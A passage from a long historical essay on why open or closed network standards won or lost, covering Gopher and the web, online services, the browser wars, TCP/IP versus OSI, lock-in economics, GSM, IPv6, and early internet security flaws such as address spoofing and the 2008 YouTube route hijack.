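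CERN's April 1993 announcement did not produce an obvious jump in the web's growth either. Requests to the first web server increased about tenfold each year from July 1991 to July 1994, so steadily that Berners-Lee, in *The World Wide Web* (1996), could not single out any date as more important. These figures cover only one server, and growth might have slowed if CERN had kept its rights.

Also that year, Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, released Mosaic, a browser that showed pictures within the text and could also open Gopher menus. The first version came out in the winter, too early for the fee to have prompted their work. Carpenter (2016), in *The Rise and Fall of the Gopher Protocol*, remembers that the web took over only after Mosaic, and that "after that it was no contest". Lee adds that CERN and the Illinois centre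 had more prestige than a campus computing department, and that the web had a better name. The Gopher team had about six people, who also answered the university's computer help line.

The two decisions were connected. Berners-Lee had been discussing an open-source licence with CERN, but after the Gopher announcement he asked for no restrictions at all, according to The History of the Web's *The web's most important decision*.

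The fee was also narrower than many people believed. McCahill (1993), in *article in september 20th issue of INFOWORLD*, explained that it covered only commercial sites running the university's own server program. Gopher's specification was still open, so anyone could write another program, and some people had. But a company choosing where to invest had reason to wonder what the university might charge for next. The fee probably did most of its damage by discouraging developers and companies whose work would have shown up in later versions of Gopher. It may have hastened Gopher's decline, but Mosaic could well have caused that anyway.

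### AOL, CompuServe and the Microsoft Network

American online services were private companies, and their customers mostly dialled in from personal computers. CompuServe, the oldest of the large ones, had about three million members by the spring of 1995. America Online (AOL) reached one million in 1994 and five million in early 1996. Each service had its own news, forums, shops and chat rooms, open only to members, and its staff decided which publishers appeared and on what terms.

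Microsoft joined them in August 1995 with the Microsoft Network (MSN), and put its icon on the desktop of every copy of Windows 95. MSN attracted about half a million members within months, but by December Bill Gates had announced that Microsoft would rebuild its whole strategy around the internet. In 1996 MSN moved its content to the web.

All three services were at a disadvantage because a newspaper on AOL could reach only AOL's members, while one with a website could reach anyone on the web, including customers of AOL, CompuServe and MSN once those services offered a browser. They had to offer one because their members could otherwise switch to a plain internet provider. CompuServe and AOL both added browsers in 1995. At the end of 1996, AOL replaced hourly charges with a flat monthly fee, which suited people who wanted to browse the web.

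AOL did very well as a gateway. It bought CompuServe's online service in 1998 and peaked in 2002 at more than 26 million American subscribers, several times as many as before it opened up. Broadband, which cable and telephone companies sold directly, ended its growth. AOL switched off its dial-up service in September 2025.

### Microsoft and the browser

In 1996 AOL made Microsoft's Internet Explorer its main browser, and in return Microsoft gave AOL a place on the Windows desktop. Microsoft wanted the deal because Netscape had most of the browser market. Microsoft's executives feared that programs would eventually run inside browsers and that customers would stop caring whether a computer had Windows.

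A company can take over an open standard by adding to it. It supports the official version, then offers extra features that work only in its own product. If enough websites use the extras, people with other browsers see broken pages and switch. Netscape had started doing this before Microsoft. By 1996 Berners-Lee was complaining of "deplorable engineering practice", in which servers looked up each visitor's browser in a table to choose what to send, and lesser-known browsers identified themselves as well-known ones to get the full page. In 1994, fear of this kind of fragmentation had led to the founding of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), where competing companies agree on common specifications.

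Microsoft could go further than Netscape because it also owned the operating system. Its ActiveX technology let web pages run components written for Windows. It also distributed a version of Java, a programming language meant to work on any computer, with additions that tied programs to Windows. CERN had released the web's code in 1993 without any conditions that might have discouraged this. It became more cautious in November 1994, when it kept the copyright on a new version of its server to stop others from turning it into proprietary software, as Smith and Flückiger explain in *Licensing the Web*. But the new server's licence still let companies release modified versions on their own terms.

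The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly by restricting computer makers, making exclusive deals with internet providers such as AOL, and misleading Java developers about its tools. The court overturned an order to split the company in two. Microsoft settled, agreeing among other things to disclose technical details that rival software needed to work with Windows.

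By then Netscape had lost. Microsoft let five years pass between versions 6 and 7 of Internet Explorer, which gave Firefox a chance to gain users. But Microsoft never controlled the server side. O'Reilly recalls that Netscape and Microsoft had each hoped to own both the browser and the server, and that the open-source server Apache won partly because outsiders could add features to it without permission. To make the web work only with its own products, Microsoft would have needed the cooperation of many people running Apache.

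Google's Chrome now has about two-thirds of the browser market. Most of its code is open source, and Microsoft's Edge browser has used the same engine since 2020. The web's specifications are still public, but Google strongly influences which new features become usable in practice.

### Chat and news feeds close

Instant messaging began as a closed business and mostly remained one. In 1999 Microsoft released a program that could exchange messages with AOL's users. AOL repeatedly changed its servers to block the program, and Microsoft eventually gave up.

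XMPP, an open protocol that began in 1999 under the name Jabber, was meant to end such disputes. It was federated, meaning that different organisations could run servers that exchanged messages, as they do with email. Google adopted it for Google Talk in 2005 and soon connected to outside servers. In 2013 Google started moving users to a new product, Hangouts, which did not connect to them. WhatsApp built its service on a modified version of XMPP, which saved it some engineering. It did not let other services connect, so using an open protocol did not make it easier for users to leave.

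RSS, a format that lets a website publish a list of its latest articles, had a similar history. Readers could follow hundreds of sites in one program, in the order the articles appeared. Google closed its popular RSS reader in July 2013, citing declining use, and Twitter stopped offering feeds the same year. Many people had begun to get their news from Facebook and Twitter, where commenting and sharing were easy and advertising paid for further development. RSS survived in podcasting, where most shows still publish a feed that any player can read.

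### Can open protocols keep up?

Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messenger Signal, argued in a 2016 essay, "The Ecosystem Is Moving", that federated services are at a lasting disadvantage because their protocols are hard to change, a difficulty Nottingham also describes. Their servers and apps adopt a new feature at different times, so users cannot rely on their friends having it. Marlinspike's main example was WhatsApp, which had just given end-to-end encryption to more than a billion people through a software update. Email users had been trying for decades to encrypt their messages, with little success.

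Matthew Hodgson, a founder of the open messaging protocol Matrix, replied in 2020 that federated systems can change quickly if their developers coordinate, and that relying on one operator is also risky. A single operator can make a service worse as quickly as it can improve it, either by choice or because a government orders it to. That year Matrix's main app made encryption the default for new private conversations. This showed that a federated system could introduce default encryption, although WhatsApp had done so four years earlier with vastly more users.

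The web partly supports both of them. It has changed a great deal since 1993 and remains open, so a federated system does not have to stagnate. But some of its fastest changes came from companies that controlled both ends of the connection. Google tested QUIC, a faster way of carrying web traffic, between Chrome and its own servers for years before the internet's standards body approved a version in 2021. Concentration helped an open system change quickly, so openness and speed are not simple alternatives.

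### Email, and what can close on top of an open layer

Email is the best-known federated service still in general use. Anyone can read its specifications and set up a server, even a home-built one, that can send messages to any address. But most people use a large provider. Google said in 2018 that Gmail had 1.5 billion users. Google and Microsoft dominate the market for business email.

Spam is a large part of the reason. The original protocol did not check who had sent a message, so receiving servers filter mail by the sender's reputation, and a new server has none. Its owner may follow every rule and still have messages land in junk folders. Filtering also works better for a company that handles billions of messages. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring anyone who sent bulk mail to their users to authenticate it and provide an easy way to unsubscribe. The requirements were sensible,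 and senders complied with them, though the two companies had not needed to change the official email standards.

Email users can still switch providers more easily than WhatsApp users can. A business that owns its domain name can move from Google to Microsoft, or to its own server, and keep the same addresses, so its customers may never notice. Someone who leaves WhatsApp has to persuade their friends to install something else. O'Reilly makes the broader point that a market stays open when it is easy to replace one component with another, whatever their licences.

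The web's success did not make every service built on it open. Facebook runs on open protocols, but one company decides who may join, what they see and which outside programs may connect. Large technology companies built what Brookings calls a "closed superstructure" on the open internet. Some of it closely resembles what the web displaced. IEEE Spectrum calls the app store a privatised version of Minitel's Kiosque. Apple approves each app, collects the money and has typically kept 30% of it, close to the share France Télécom took.

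An open layer can even help closed businesses grow. Facebook's users already had browsers and internet connections, so it did not have to give away terminals or build a telephone network, as the French state had done. It could also reach customers in most countries without negotiating with each carrier. The open layer spared Facebook the costs that had confined Minitel to France, and Facebook could still close the layer it owned.

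## Did the winners win because they were open?

The argument for open systems depends on the claim that TCP/IP and the web won because they were open. But TCP/IP was also free, finished, subsidised and early, so it could have won for those reasons instead. The web's win over Gopher is also hard to attribute to openness, because Gopher's fee and the Mosaic browser arrived in the same year and either could explain it.

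### Comparing TCP/IP with each rival

TCP/IP had to beat OSI, X.25, manufacturers' designs such as IBM's SNA and Digital's DECnet, and IPX, the protocol in Novell's office networks. Most accounts compare it only with OSI, which makes almost any explanation seem plausible, but an advantage that another rival shared cannot explain why that rival lost.

The best explanation for OSI's defeat is that TCP/IP had working products. *The Battle Between Standards* (Maathuis and Smit, 2003) uses trade magazines from the 1980s to show what buyers knew at the time. OSI's committees had settled a disagreement over the transport layer, which does the same job as TCP, by approving five versions of it. One 1987 article estimated that fully testing a transport product would involve 100 million scenarios. Daniel Karrenberg of EUnet told a reporter in 1989 that his users never asked whether something was OSI.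 They wanted to run a particular graphics program, and only TCP/IP could do it. But X.25, SNA and DECnet had all worked for years, so having a finished product did not set TCP/IP apart from them.

TCP/IP's main advantage over those rivals was that it could join different kinds of networks. Louis Pouzin, the inventor of Cyclades, wrote in 1991 that governments and companies always recommended OSI, but that in practice it was easier to build a network from one manufacturer's equipment or to connect mixed equipment with TCP. A company with machines from several makers could not use the single-manufacturer approach, and TCP/IP could also run over an X.25 line that the company already rented. But IPX and OSI's own datagram protocol could also connect networks.

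The best evidence that openness mattered is the defeat of Novell's IPX by IPv4. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, a study for the board that oversees the internet's architecture, Thaler and Aboba (2008) judged that IPX was at first the better design. It was a finished product, and it could arguably have grown larger than IPv4 before it had problems. But Novell kept the specification and the code to itself, while anyone could build on the TCP/IP code in Berkeley's version of Unix. Thaler and Aboba report that many people consider this the main reason IPv4 won. They add that ARPA paid for the Berkeley code, so even here openness is hard to separate from subsidy.

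The subsidies also covered internet connections. From 1985 the NSF required any university that it funded for a connection to use TCP/IP and give all qualified users access. The Internet Hall of Fame (2015) credits steady support from NSF and ARPA throughout the 1980s, along with the engineers' habit of testing prototypes. OSI also had public money and purchasing mandates, so government support in general cannot explain the result, although the American money arrived earlier and paid for things that people could use.

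Price probably mattered too. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told the historian Andrew Russell (2013), for *The Internet That Wasn't*, that OSI was more complete and elaborate but expensive, while TCP/IP was "free, available, you just have to load it". Manufacturers also had to buy OSI's documents on paper, one copy at a time. But plenty of customers paid for TCP/IP. In *Quantifying OSI*, Dave Crocker (2026) recalls working for a company that sold TCP/IP software and made a very large share of its revenue in Europe, where OSI was supposed to be strongest. One of its larger customers was the computing department of ISO, the organisation that published the OSI standards.

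Timing is the hardest explanation to test. When Crocker asked customers in about 1989 what they would need to move from TCP/IP to OSI, all of them wanted help moving the other way. The US standards institute, which had promoted OSI, wrote in 1994 that things might have gone quite differently if affordable OSI products had been widely available before TCP/IP became entrenched. That explanation is plausible for OSI but doesn't apply to X.25 or SNA, which both reached the market years before TCP/IP.

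No single advantage explains all these wins. Finished products explain the win over OSI fairly well, the ability to join networks explains the wins over SNA and DECnet, and free code explains the win over IPX.

### Russell's case that OSI was more open

Russell reverses the usual story. In his account OSI had the more open process, and that openness ruined it.

ISO's rules let any interested party take part in the design, so companies and carriers with incompatible business plans sat on the same committees. Hundreds of engineers attended, and delegates argued over details as small as whether a standard should read "you will comply" or "you should comply". They included both datagrams and virtual circuits instead of choosing one, which made the standard bigger and more complicated.

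The rules also let opponents take part. IBM had the most to lose from a standard that let customers mix equipment from different makers, and it sent a capable team. John Day, a member of the American delegation, remembered IBM's representatives intervening in the others' quarrels at just the right moments. "IBM played them like a violin," he wrote. Charles Bachman, OSI's first chairman, had foreseen how hard agreement would be. In 1978 he asked an audience to imagine ten competing computer companies, ten telephone companies and experts from ten nations agreeing on anything in the foreseeable future.

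Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn avoided all this by working among ARPA's contractors, with ample money and no carriers involved. In *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, an exchange on a mailing list for internet historians, Sullivan (2026) summarizes Russell's view as being that Cerf and Kahn had only one customer to satisfy, the US Defense Department. A later chapter by Russell, *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*, opens with slides from the 1992 talk in which David Clark rejected "kings, presidents and voting". On one slide, Clark set out a choice the internet's engineers would have to make as their numbers grew, between "Open process – let all voices be heard" and "Closed process – make progress".

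Russell's evidence on OSI's delays is convincing, but the delays don't prove that OSI was open. In *The Great Debate*, a network engineer who signs himself karl recalls that his small company considered joining the OSI committees but found that the entry fees suited firms the size of IBM. OSI may have been open mostly to the organisations with the strongest reasons to obstruct it.

### The right to use and the right to vote

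Several people who built the internet have answered Russell. In *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, Dave Crocker (2026) accepts that ARPA funded the work and sometimes intervened at important moments, but says that day-to-day decisions required agreement among very independent people. He thinks the larger difference was that OSI's committees sought unanimity, while the internet's engineers settled for "rough consensus" and could go ahead over the objections of a few. As a result, OSI's designers tended to include everything that anyone wanted, while the internet's designers included what nearly everyone wanted.

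Steve Crocker (2026), who wrote the first rules for the internet's technical documents and took part in the same exchange, thinks that having a single funder mattered less than having designers who were their own first users. ARPA's contracts placed no limits on sharing the results, so the researchers had in effect given the technology away before they created it. But BBN, the contractor that built the ARPANET's switches, declared its code proprietary and tried to keep it from a possible competitor. ARPA's computing office was between directors, so the decision fell to Crocker, who made the code available to anyone who wanted it.

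That story partly supports Russell, because an official at a single powerful funder could make a contractor share its code, and no OSI committee had that authority over IBM. The internet's products were open long before its process was fully open. The process was narrow while the internet's designers made the main decisions, and by Dave Crocker's account it became fully open only around 1987.

Thaler and Aboba's case studies also found that free code and a public specification improved a protocol's early chances, but that an open process for maintaining it made little difference until it had already succeeded. The web and SSH, a program for logging in securely to distant computers, both started without such a process. SSH spread quickly even though experts criticised how it decided which machines to trust. Users cared that they could install it without waiting for anyone else.

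So Russell and his critics disagree less than it appears, because he is writing about who could vote on the design and they are mostly writing about who could use it. A student in 1988 had no say in TCP/IP's design but could read the specification, copy the code and write a new program. That freedom seems to have mattered more for early adoption than a vote on the design. But most of the evidence comes from people on the winning side, who have reason to remember their own methods favorably.

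### How an early lead becomes permanent

A technology can also win without being better or more open than its rival. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how with a simple model.

Two technologies, A and B, become more useful as more people adopt them. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses one technology and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. For someone who prefers B, let *a* and *b* be the value of each technology on its own, and let *s* be the value that each earlier adopter adds. If A already has *n*A users and B has *n*B, this person compares

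value of A = *a* + *s* × *n*A

value of B = *b* + *s* × *n*B

and chooses A, against their own taste, when

*n*A − *n*B > (*b* − *a*) / *s*

Suppose B is worth 100 to this person and A is worth 80, a gap of 20, and each earlier adopter of either one adds 0.5 to its value. The threshold is 20 / 0.5 = 40. If A has 140 users and B has 100, both are worth 150 and the person has no reason to prefer either. With one more user, A is worth 150.5 and the person chooses it. From then on even the people who like B choose A, so A's lead can only grow, which Arthur called lock-in.

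People who prefer A also have a threshold. Suppose their preference is stronger, with a gap of 30, so they switch only when B leads by more than 60. The lead then moves up and down at random, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes, until it crosses one of the thresholds. This takes about 2,400 adopters on average, and A wins about 60% of the time. A would be the better choice for this population as a whole, because its supporters would lose more by switching than B's would. But in the other 40% of cases, everyone ends up with B simply because of the order in which people arrived.

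*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the model, explicitly assumes that both technologies are freely available to everyone and that nobody owns them or sets their price. The winning and losing technologies are therefore both open, but a historian who studied only the winner might well conclude that it won because it was open.

The model also suggests why the timing of government support matters. Before lock-in, modest support can decide the winner, but afterwards a small subsidy to the loser achieves nothing. ARPA and the NSF promoted TCP/IP when computer networks had few users, whereas the US government's order to buy OSI took effect only after TCP/IP had spread widely.

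IBM had an enormous lead over the ARPANET at the end of the 1970s, so by Arthur's reasoning SNA should have been unbeatable. But Arthur assumes that adopters can choose only one technology, and users of real networks could often have both.

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes products that become more valuable to each buyer as more people use them, and points out that compatibility determines which users count. If two telephone networks connect, customers of the smaller one can call everyone on both. The owner of a large network therefore tends to resist compatibility, because it would give away an advantage, while the owner of a small network tends to want it. AOL resisted compatibility in 1999 when it blocked Microsoft's messaging program.

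The carriers could not easily do the same to TCP/IP, because IP packets could travel inside X.25 with no change to the switches. Sites could therefore adopt IP one at a time, and it could be worth using before it overtook X.25.

Katz and Shapiro also stressed that buyers act on what they expect others to buy. Living Economics, summarising their later work, gives the example of IBM's first personal computer, which people expected to succeed because IBM backed it. Expectations should also have favoured OSI, which many experts in the 1980s called inevitable. But buyers who expected OSI to win still needed a network in the meantime. Many installed TCP/IP as a stopgap, and these networks became the installed base that OSI would have had to replace.

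### Did the better standard win?

Economists disagree about how often lock-in leaves people with an inferior product. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think it hardly ever does. They accept that early choices have lasting effects, but distinguish three kinds. Some choices last because equipment is durable, and do no harm. Others turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known. They see a market failure only in the third kind, where people knew of a better alternative and could have had it, but still ended up with the worse one.

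Maathuis and Smit applied that last test to TCP/IP's victory and found no failure. Reviewers had criticised OSI's protocols as slow, complicated and late, and products from different makers often could not work together. But the reviewers preferred OSI in some respects. Its file-transfer protocol did more than the internet's, and its designers had paid more attention to security and the supply of addresses. Internet engineers later borrowed some of its better parts, including a simplified version of its directory, which companies still use to look up staff and computers.

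Maathuis and Smit's study has a weakness, which they partly admit. Liebowitz and Margolis define a superior standard as one that buyers would value more if both standards had the same market share, but Maathuis and Smit count TCP/IP's large installed base, and the expertise that came with it, among its qualities. They also count its price and prompt availability, which owed much to public funding. They concede that network effects may have influenced the reviews, and they interviewed none of the managers who made the decisions.

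Their best evidence against lock-in is that organisations switched. SURFnet, the Dutch university network, was running X.25 and could have kept it, but in 1992 it added a separate IP network and published measurements showing that IP was nearly five times faster when it did not travel inside X.25. Their market figures also suggest that the contest was still open in business then. In multinational companies, TCP/IP's share of network traffic rose from 15% in 1989 to 18% in 1991, while OSI's rose from 2% to an estimated 4%. Most of the rest presumably belonged to proprietary systems such as SNA.

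Thaler and Aboba disagree with Maathuis and Smit mostly about what counts as quality. Thaler and Aboba conclude that technical quality had little to do with a protocol's early success, but they treat free code and ease of adoption as separate from quality, whereas Maathuis and Smit include price and availability in it. Under either definition, TCP/IP was a reasonable purchase for a manager in 1990, and its openness was only one of the reasons.

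### GSM, WAPI and IPv6

Committees and governments, as well as informal engineers, can create successful standards, as Europe's mobile phones show. Europe's state telephone administrations began work on GSM, a digital mobile standard, in 1982, and later handed it to a new European standards institute. In 1987 operators from thirteen countries promised to open networks by 1991, and the European Community told its members to reserve radio frequencies for them. The first network opened in Finland in 1991. By 2006 GSM had more than two billion users, about four-fifths of the world's mobile customers. American regulators had let each operator choose its own digital standard, and the country ended up with several incompatible ones.

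GSM was less open than TCP/IP. A few manufacturers held important patents and traded licences with one another, which made entry expensive for everyone else. Its encryption methods were secret. But the operators had committed to buying equipment by a certain date, so manufacturers knew they would have customers. A GSM phone was also useful to its first owner, because it could call any ordinary telephone.

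China's attempt to set a wireless standard shows that government backing is not enough to make a standard win. In 2003 China announced that all Wi-Fi equipment sold in the country would have to include WAPI, a Chinese security system. WAPI used a secret cipher, and foreign manufacturers could obtain it only by working with designated Chinese companies. After protests from the United States, China postponed the requirement indefinitely in 2004. Two years later ISO's members rejected WAPI as an international standard and chose the Wi-Fi industry's own design. China later required Wi-Fi phones to support WAPI, and manufacturers included both systems.

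GSM succeeded with secret ciphers, so secrecy alone does not explain WAPI's failure. The more important difference is that GSM offered something new, while WAPI addressed serious flaws in Wi-Fi's original security that the industry had already started to repair. Manufacturers sold the same equipment worldwide and had little to gain from a second system that only one country required.

By contrast, IPv6, the successor to IPv4, was open. Its specification was free, anyone could join the working groups, and several governments encouraged adoption, with Japan offering companies financial incentives. It still spread slowly, because a computer with only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. Early adopters had to run both protocols and gained little from IPv6 until others adopted it too.

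Meanwhile, a less elegant solution, network address translation, removed much of the urgency by letting many computers share one IPv4 address through a router. A household or company could install it without asking anyone. It interfered with some applications, and its makers did not follow a clear common specification, but people adopted it anyway because it solved their own problem immediately.

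### Conditions that predict success better than openness

According to Thaler and Aboba, meeting a real need and benefiting the first users before everyone else joins matter more to a protocol's success than openness. They found that open code and specifications were important mainly when competing protocols were similar on those two conditions. Early benefits may matter less when someone with money or authority can move a whole group of users together, as was the case with GSM and the ARPANET.

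With that change, the cases suggest five conditions:

- The product already works and does something that people need.
- The first users benefit on their own, or a funder or regulator can get enough of them to move at once.
- It works with the equipment and services that people already have.
- The people who bear the cost of changing also receive the benefit.
- Nobody can later raise the price or withdraw permission, which matters most when a similar product offers that assurance.

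| Standard | Result | Could anyone use it? | Government support | What the first users gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP | Won | Yes | American research agencies | Connections between networks they already had |
| OSI | Lost | Yes, but the documents cost money | Mandates in Europe and the US | Little, until products were ready |
| GSM | Won | Yes, subject to patents | European states | Mobile calls to any telephone |
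| WAPI | Lost | Only through designated firms at first | China | Little that Wi-Fi did not offer |
| IPv6 | Slow | Yes | Several governments | Little, while others stayed on IPv4 |

The fourth condition helps to explain why multicast failed despite being open. Multicast sent one copy of a broadcast across the internet and duplicated it only where the routes to different viewers divided. The specification and code were free, and the process was open. But every router along the way had to support it, so network operators would have paid for something that mainly helped broadcasters. It also cut the traffic that some operators charged for. Broadcasters sent a separate copy to each viewer instead.

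Closed designs can also succeed if they meet the other conditions. WEP, the security system in early Wi-Fi, was badly designed and depended on a proprietary cipher. It spread because there was no alternative and each owner could switch it on without consulting anyone. WAP, an early closed system for bringing web pages to mobile phones, failed, but it gave users a poor experience and required each telephone company to install special equipment. It might have failed even if it had been free. People sometimes cite it as proof that closed standards lose, because it had royalties, restricted documents and a $27,000 fee to join the group that controlled it.

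These conditions fit the cases partly because they came from the cases. With five conditions and five rows in a table, some pattern was likely to appear. Thaler and Aboba chose their eight case studies themselves and describe them as a sample "sufficient to justify the conclusions". Their scoring can also be uncertain. They attribute the success of RADIUS, a protocol for checking passwords, partly to its open maintenance process, but they also note in the same case study that it had no such process at first.

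Research on larger numbers of standards has not settled the question. Van de Kaa and colleagues (2014) wrote that it was still unclear which factors decide standards battles, and that most of the few empirical studies covered a single industry. Jakobs, in *Why Then Did the X.400 E-mail Standard Fail?*, found that neither the usual explanations for winning a standards battle nor two popular explanations for the internet's victory could account for the failure of OSI's e-mail system.

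Memory narrows the sample further. People remember TCP/IP and the web because they use them every day, and OSI because it lost to TCP/IP. They have mostly forgotten the many open protocols that attracted no users and never had a famous rival. They are also less likely to mention Microsoft Windows, which was proprietary and took over desktop computers while TCP/IP was taking over networks.

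## What did the internet's open design cost in security?

TCP/IP spread partly because a network or computer had to do so little to join, but there was also very little checking. In the early internet, a computer could put a false return address on a packet, a network could announce a route to addresses it did not own, and anyone could send email in someone else's name. Engineers have spent more than thirty years trying to close these gaps. Openness only partly explains them, because the telephone companies' closed network had very similar gaps.

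### Survivability first, accountability last

According to *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988), the internet's architects wanted above all to connect existing networks. They also had seven secondary goals, ranked by importance. The first was to keep communication going when networks or routers failed, and the last was accountability, meaning a record of who used which resources. The order reflected the project's military funding, since in wartime using whatever equipment still works matters more than knowing who used it. Clark wrote that a commercial network would clearly have reversed the list.

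The paper's list of goals for the internet does not include the word "security", and its passage on surviving failures does not suggest that someone might cause one deliberately. When Clark drew up a new list for a future internet in about 2008, he put security first. In his 2013 commentary on the paper, he called its absence from the original list "somewhat odd" and had trouble reconstructing what he and his colleagues had been thinking.

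Designing the internet to survive failures also weakened its security. Because routers keep no record of a transfer, they cannot detect whether a computer is following the rules, and Clark saw few ways to discipline one that breaks them. Van Jacobson's remedy for congestion likewise worked only if the sending computers' software slowed down voluntarily.

Encryption could have helped, but in 1989 the equipment was expensive, often slow and rare outside the military. The Defense Department encrypted the lines between the switches of its own network, including those carrying unclassified traffic. For security, civilian users mostly relied on knowing one another.

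### The worm and the forged address

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between machines. It disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, according to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), a comparison of internet protocols with the newer ones for AI agents. The Morris worm, often described as the moment when the internet's trusting design failed, abused lists of trusted machines, but it also depended on programming mistakes and weak passwords, which administrators could fix without changing TCP/IP.

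Steven Bellovin, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, had by then nearly finished *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (1989), a paper on flaws that were harder to fix. He ignored programming mistakes and looked for weaknesses that would remain "regardless of the correctness of any implementations". Many came from treating a packet's source address as proof of who had sent it. The sending computer writes that address, much as the sender of a letter writes the return address on the envelope.

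Suppose a university server lets a colleague's computer run commands on it without a password, as many Unix machines did. An attacker could exploit this as follows:

1. The attacker asks the server to open a connection, giving the colleague's address as the source.
2. The server sends its reply, which contains a starting number for the connection, to the colleague's computer. The attacker never sees it.
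3. The attacker has to send that number back. On Berkeley's version of Unix it rose by a fixed amount each second and each time someone connected, so the attacker can work it out from an ordinary connection made moments before.
4. The server accepts the guess and runs the attacker's commands.

Morris had discovered this attack too, before he wrote the worm. Few people took much notice until the 1990s, when the hacker Kevin Mitnick used it against the computers of Tsutomu Shimomura, a security researcher who then helped track him down.

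In a 2004 commentary, *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*, Bellovin conceded some of his critics' points. TCP's designers had never promised that the starting sequence numbers would be hard to guess. Berkeley's programmers had added login by address as a convenience, and no official standard had approved it. The protocol made forgery possible, but much of the danger came from software that relied on the address anyway.

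Email had a similar weakness because it did not check who sent a message. The domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, was also vulnerable. An attacker who could guess the number attached to a DNS query could send a false answer before the real one arrived, and some software made the number easy to guess by always counting from zero. The false answer could send people to an impostor's machine even though they had typed the right name.

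### How Pakistan took YouTube offline

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which find routes to one another using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), first sketched by two engineers on napkins in 1989. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver to. The neighbours pass the announcement on, adding their own identifying numbers to the path. The original design included no check on whether the first network had any right to the addresses.

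The number after a slash gives the size of a block. An address in IPv4, the older internet address format, has 32 binary digits. A /22 block fixes the first 22 and leaves ten free, so it has 1,024 addresses, while a /24 block has 256. If a router has routes for both a /22 and a /24 inside it, it uses the /24 route for every address in the smaller block. In *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), a blog post from the day of the incident, Bellovin compared announcing the smaller block to announcing a particular street instead of the whole city. The rule is useful when, for example, a company announces a large block from its headquarters and a smaller part of it from a branch office.

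On 24 February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a route to a block containing YouTube's addresses, so that its customers' requests would go to its own machines. It meant the route for Pakistan only, but the announcement got out. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, a reconstruction by the registry that allocates addresses in Europe and the Middle East, gives the times in UTC:

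- **Before the incident:** YouTube was announcing a /22 block that included the three addresses of youtube.com.
- **18:47:** Pakistan Telecom announced a /24 inside that block. Its international carrier, PCCW Global, passed the route on, and within two minutes it had spread as far as it ever would.
- **20:07:** YouTube announced the same /24. Routers now had two equally specific routes and chose between them by other rules, such as preferring the shorter path, so Pakistan kept part of the traffic.
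- **20:18:** YouTube announced the two halves of the /24 separately, as /25 blocks. These beat Pakistan's route wherever they arrived, but many networks ignore announcements for such small blocks. A later check found them at only 21 of RIPE NCC's observation points, compared with 105 for the /24.
- **21:01:** PCCW Global withdrew the false route.

Bellovin wrote that YouTube was offline worldwide for about an hour. The false route lasted two and a quarter hours, though YouTube started to regain traffic after 80 minutes. RIPE NCC's records show which routes networks received but not how many people lost access.

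PCCW Global could have prevented this by refusing to accept routes from a customer for addresses that the customer did not hold. Networks further away had no evidence for the route except that a neighbour had passed it on. An analysis published by CircleID called this a problem of "transitive trust". Encrypting the link between two neighbours would not have solved it because, as Bellovin put it, neighbours "may be deceived rather than dishonest".

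Engineers had known about the danger for years. In 1997 a provider accidentally announced that it had the best routes to most of the internet. Even after it switched off its router, routes took more than four hours to stabilize. Spammers later hijacked addresses, sent their mail and withdrew the route before anyone could trace them.

### The repairs

Engineers had technical solutions to most of these problems well before people used those solutions widely. The table includes IPv6 for comparison, although it is not mainly a security measure.

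| Retrofit | What it does | Specified | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encrypts web traffic and confirms which site the browser has reached | 2000 | Half of the most popular sites still defaulted to HTTP in 2017; now the norm |
| DNSSEC | Adds signatures to domain-name answers | 2005 | Single-digit percentages |
| Route-origin certificates | State which network may announce a block of addresses | 2012 | About 70% of routes in October 2026, but far fewer networks check them |
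| Email authentication | Lets a receiving server check the sender's domain | 2006 onwards | Usual for bulk mail, patchy elsewhere |
| IPv6 | Supplies more addresses | 1998 | About half of users |

Backward compatibility adds to the difficulty. A website that introduces encryption must also serve visitors whose software is out of date. If the site still accepts the old method, an attacker may be able to trick newer software into using it too.

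The three email authentication standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, appeared between 2006 and 2015. They let a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail, sign messages and tell receivers what to do with mail that fails the checks. Many domains ignored them or published a policy that blocked nothing. Google and Yahoo's 2024 rules for bulk senders had a much quicker effect. Google reported that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users fell by 65% that year.

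### When is a repair worth adopting?

A network has to pay for a retrofit itself, but much of the benefit may depend on what other networks do. Let *c* be the cost of adopting it and *p* the benefit a network would get even if nobody else adopted it. Let *n* be the share of other networks that have adopted it, and *s* the further benefit the network would get if all of them had. The network gains from adopting when

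*p* + *s* × *n* > *c*

which is the same as

*n* > (*c* − *p*) / *s*

Suppose adoption costs 10, the benefit to a lone adopter is 2, and the further benefit at full adoption is 20. The threshold is (10 − 2) / 20, or 40%. If every network adopted the retrofit, each would get a benefit of 22 for a cost of 10. But when only 10% have adopted it, the benefit is 4, so a sensible manager waits. If they all wait, adoption never reaches 40%. Economists call this a collective-action problem. It is closely related to Arthur's model of lock-in, except that here the alternative to adopting is doing nothing rather than choosing a rival technology.

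DNSSEC comes close to this case. Signing a domain's records achieves little unless the people looking up the domain use servers that check signatures, and checking achieves little while few domains are signed. Bellovin also blamed the slow start on the difficulty of getting the design right, so incentives were not the only obstacle.

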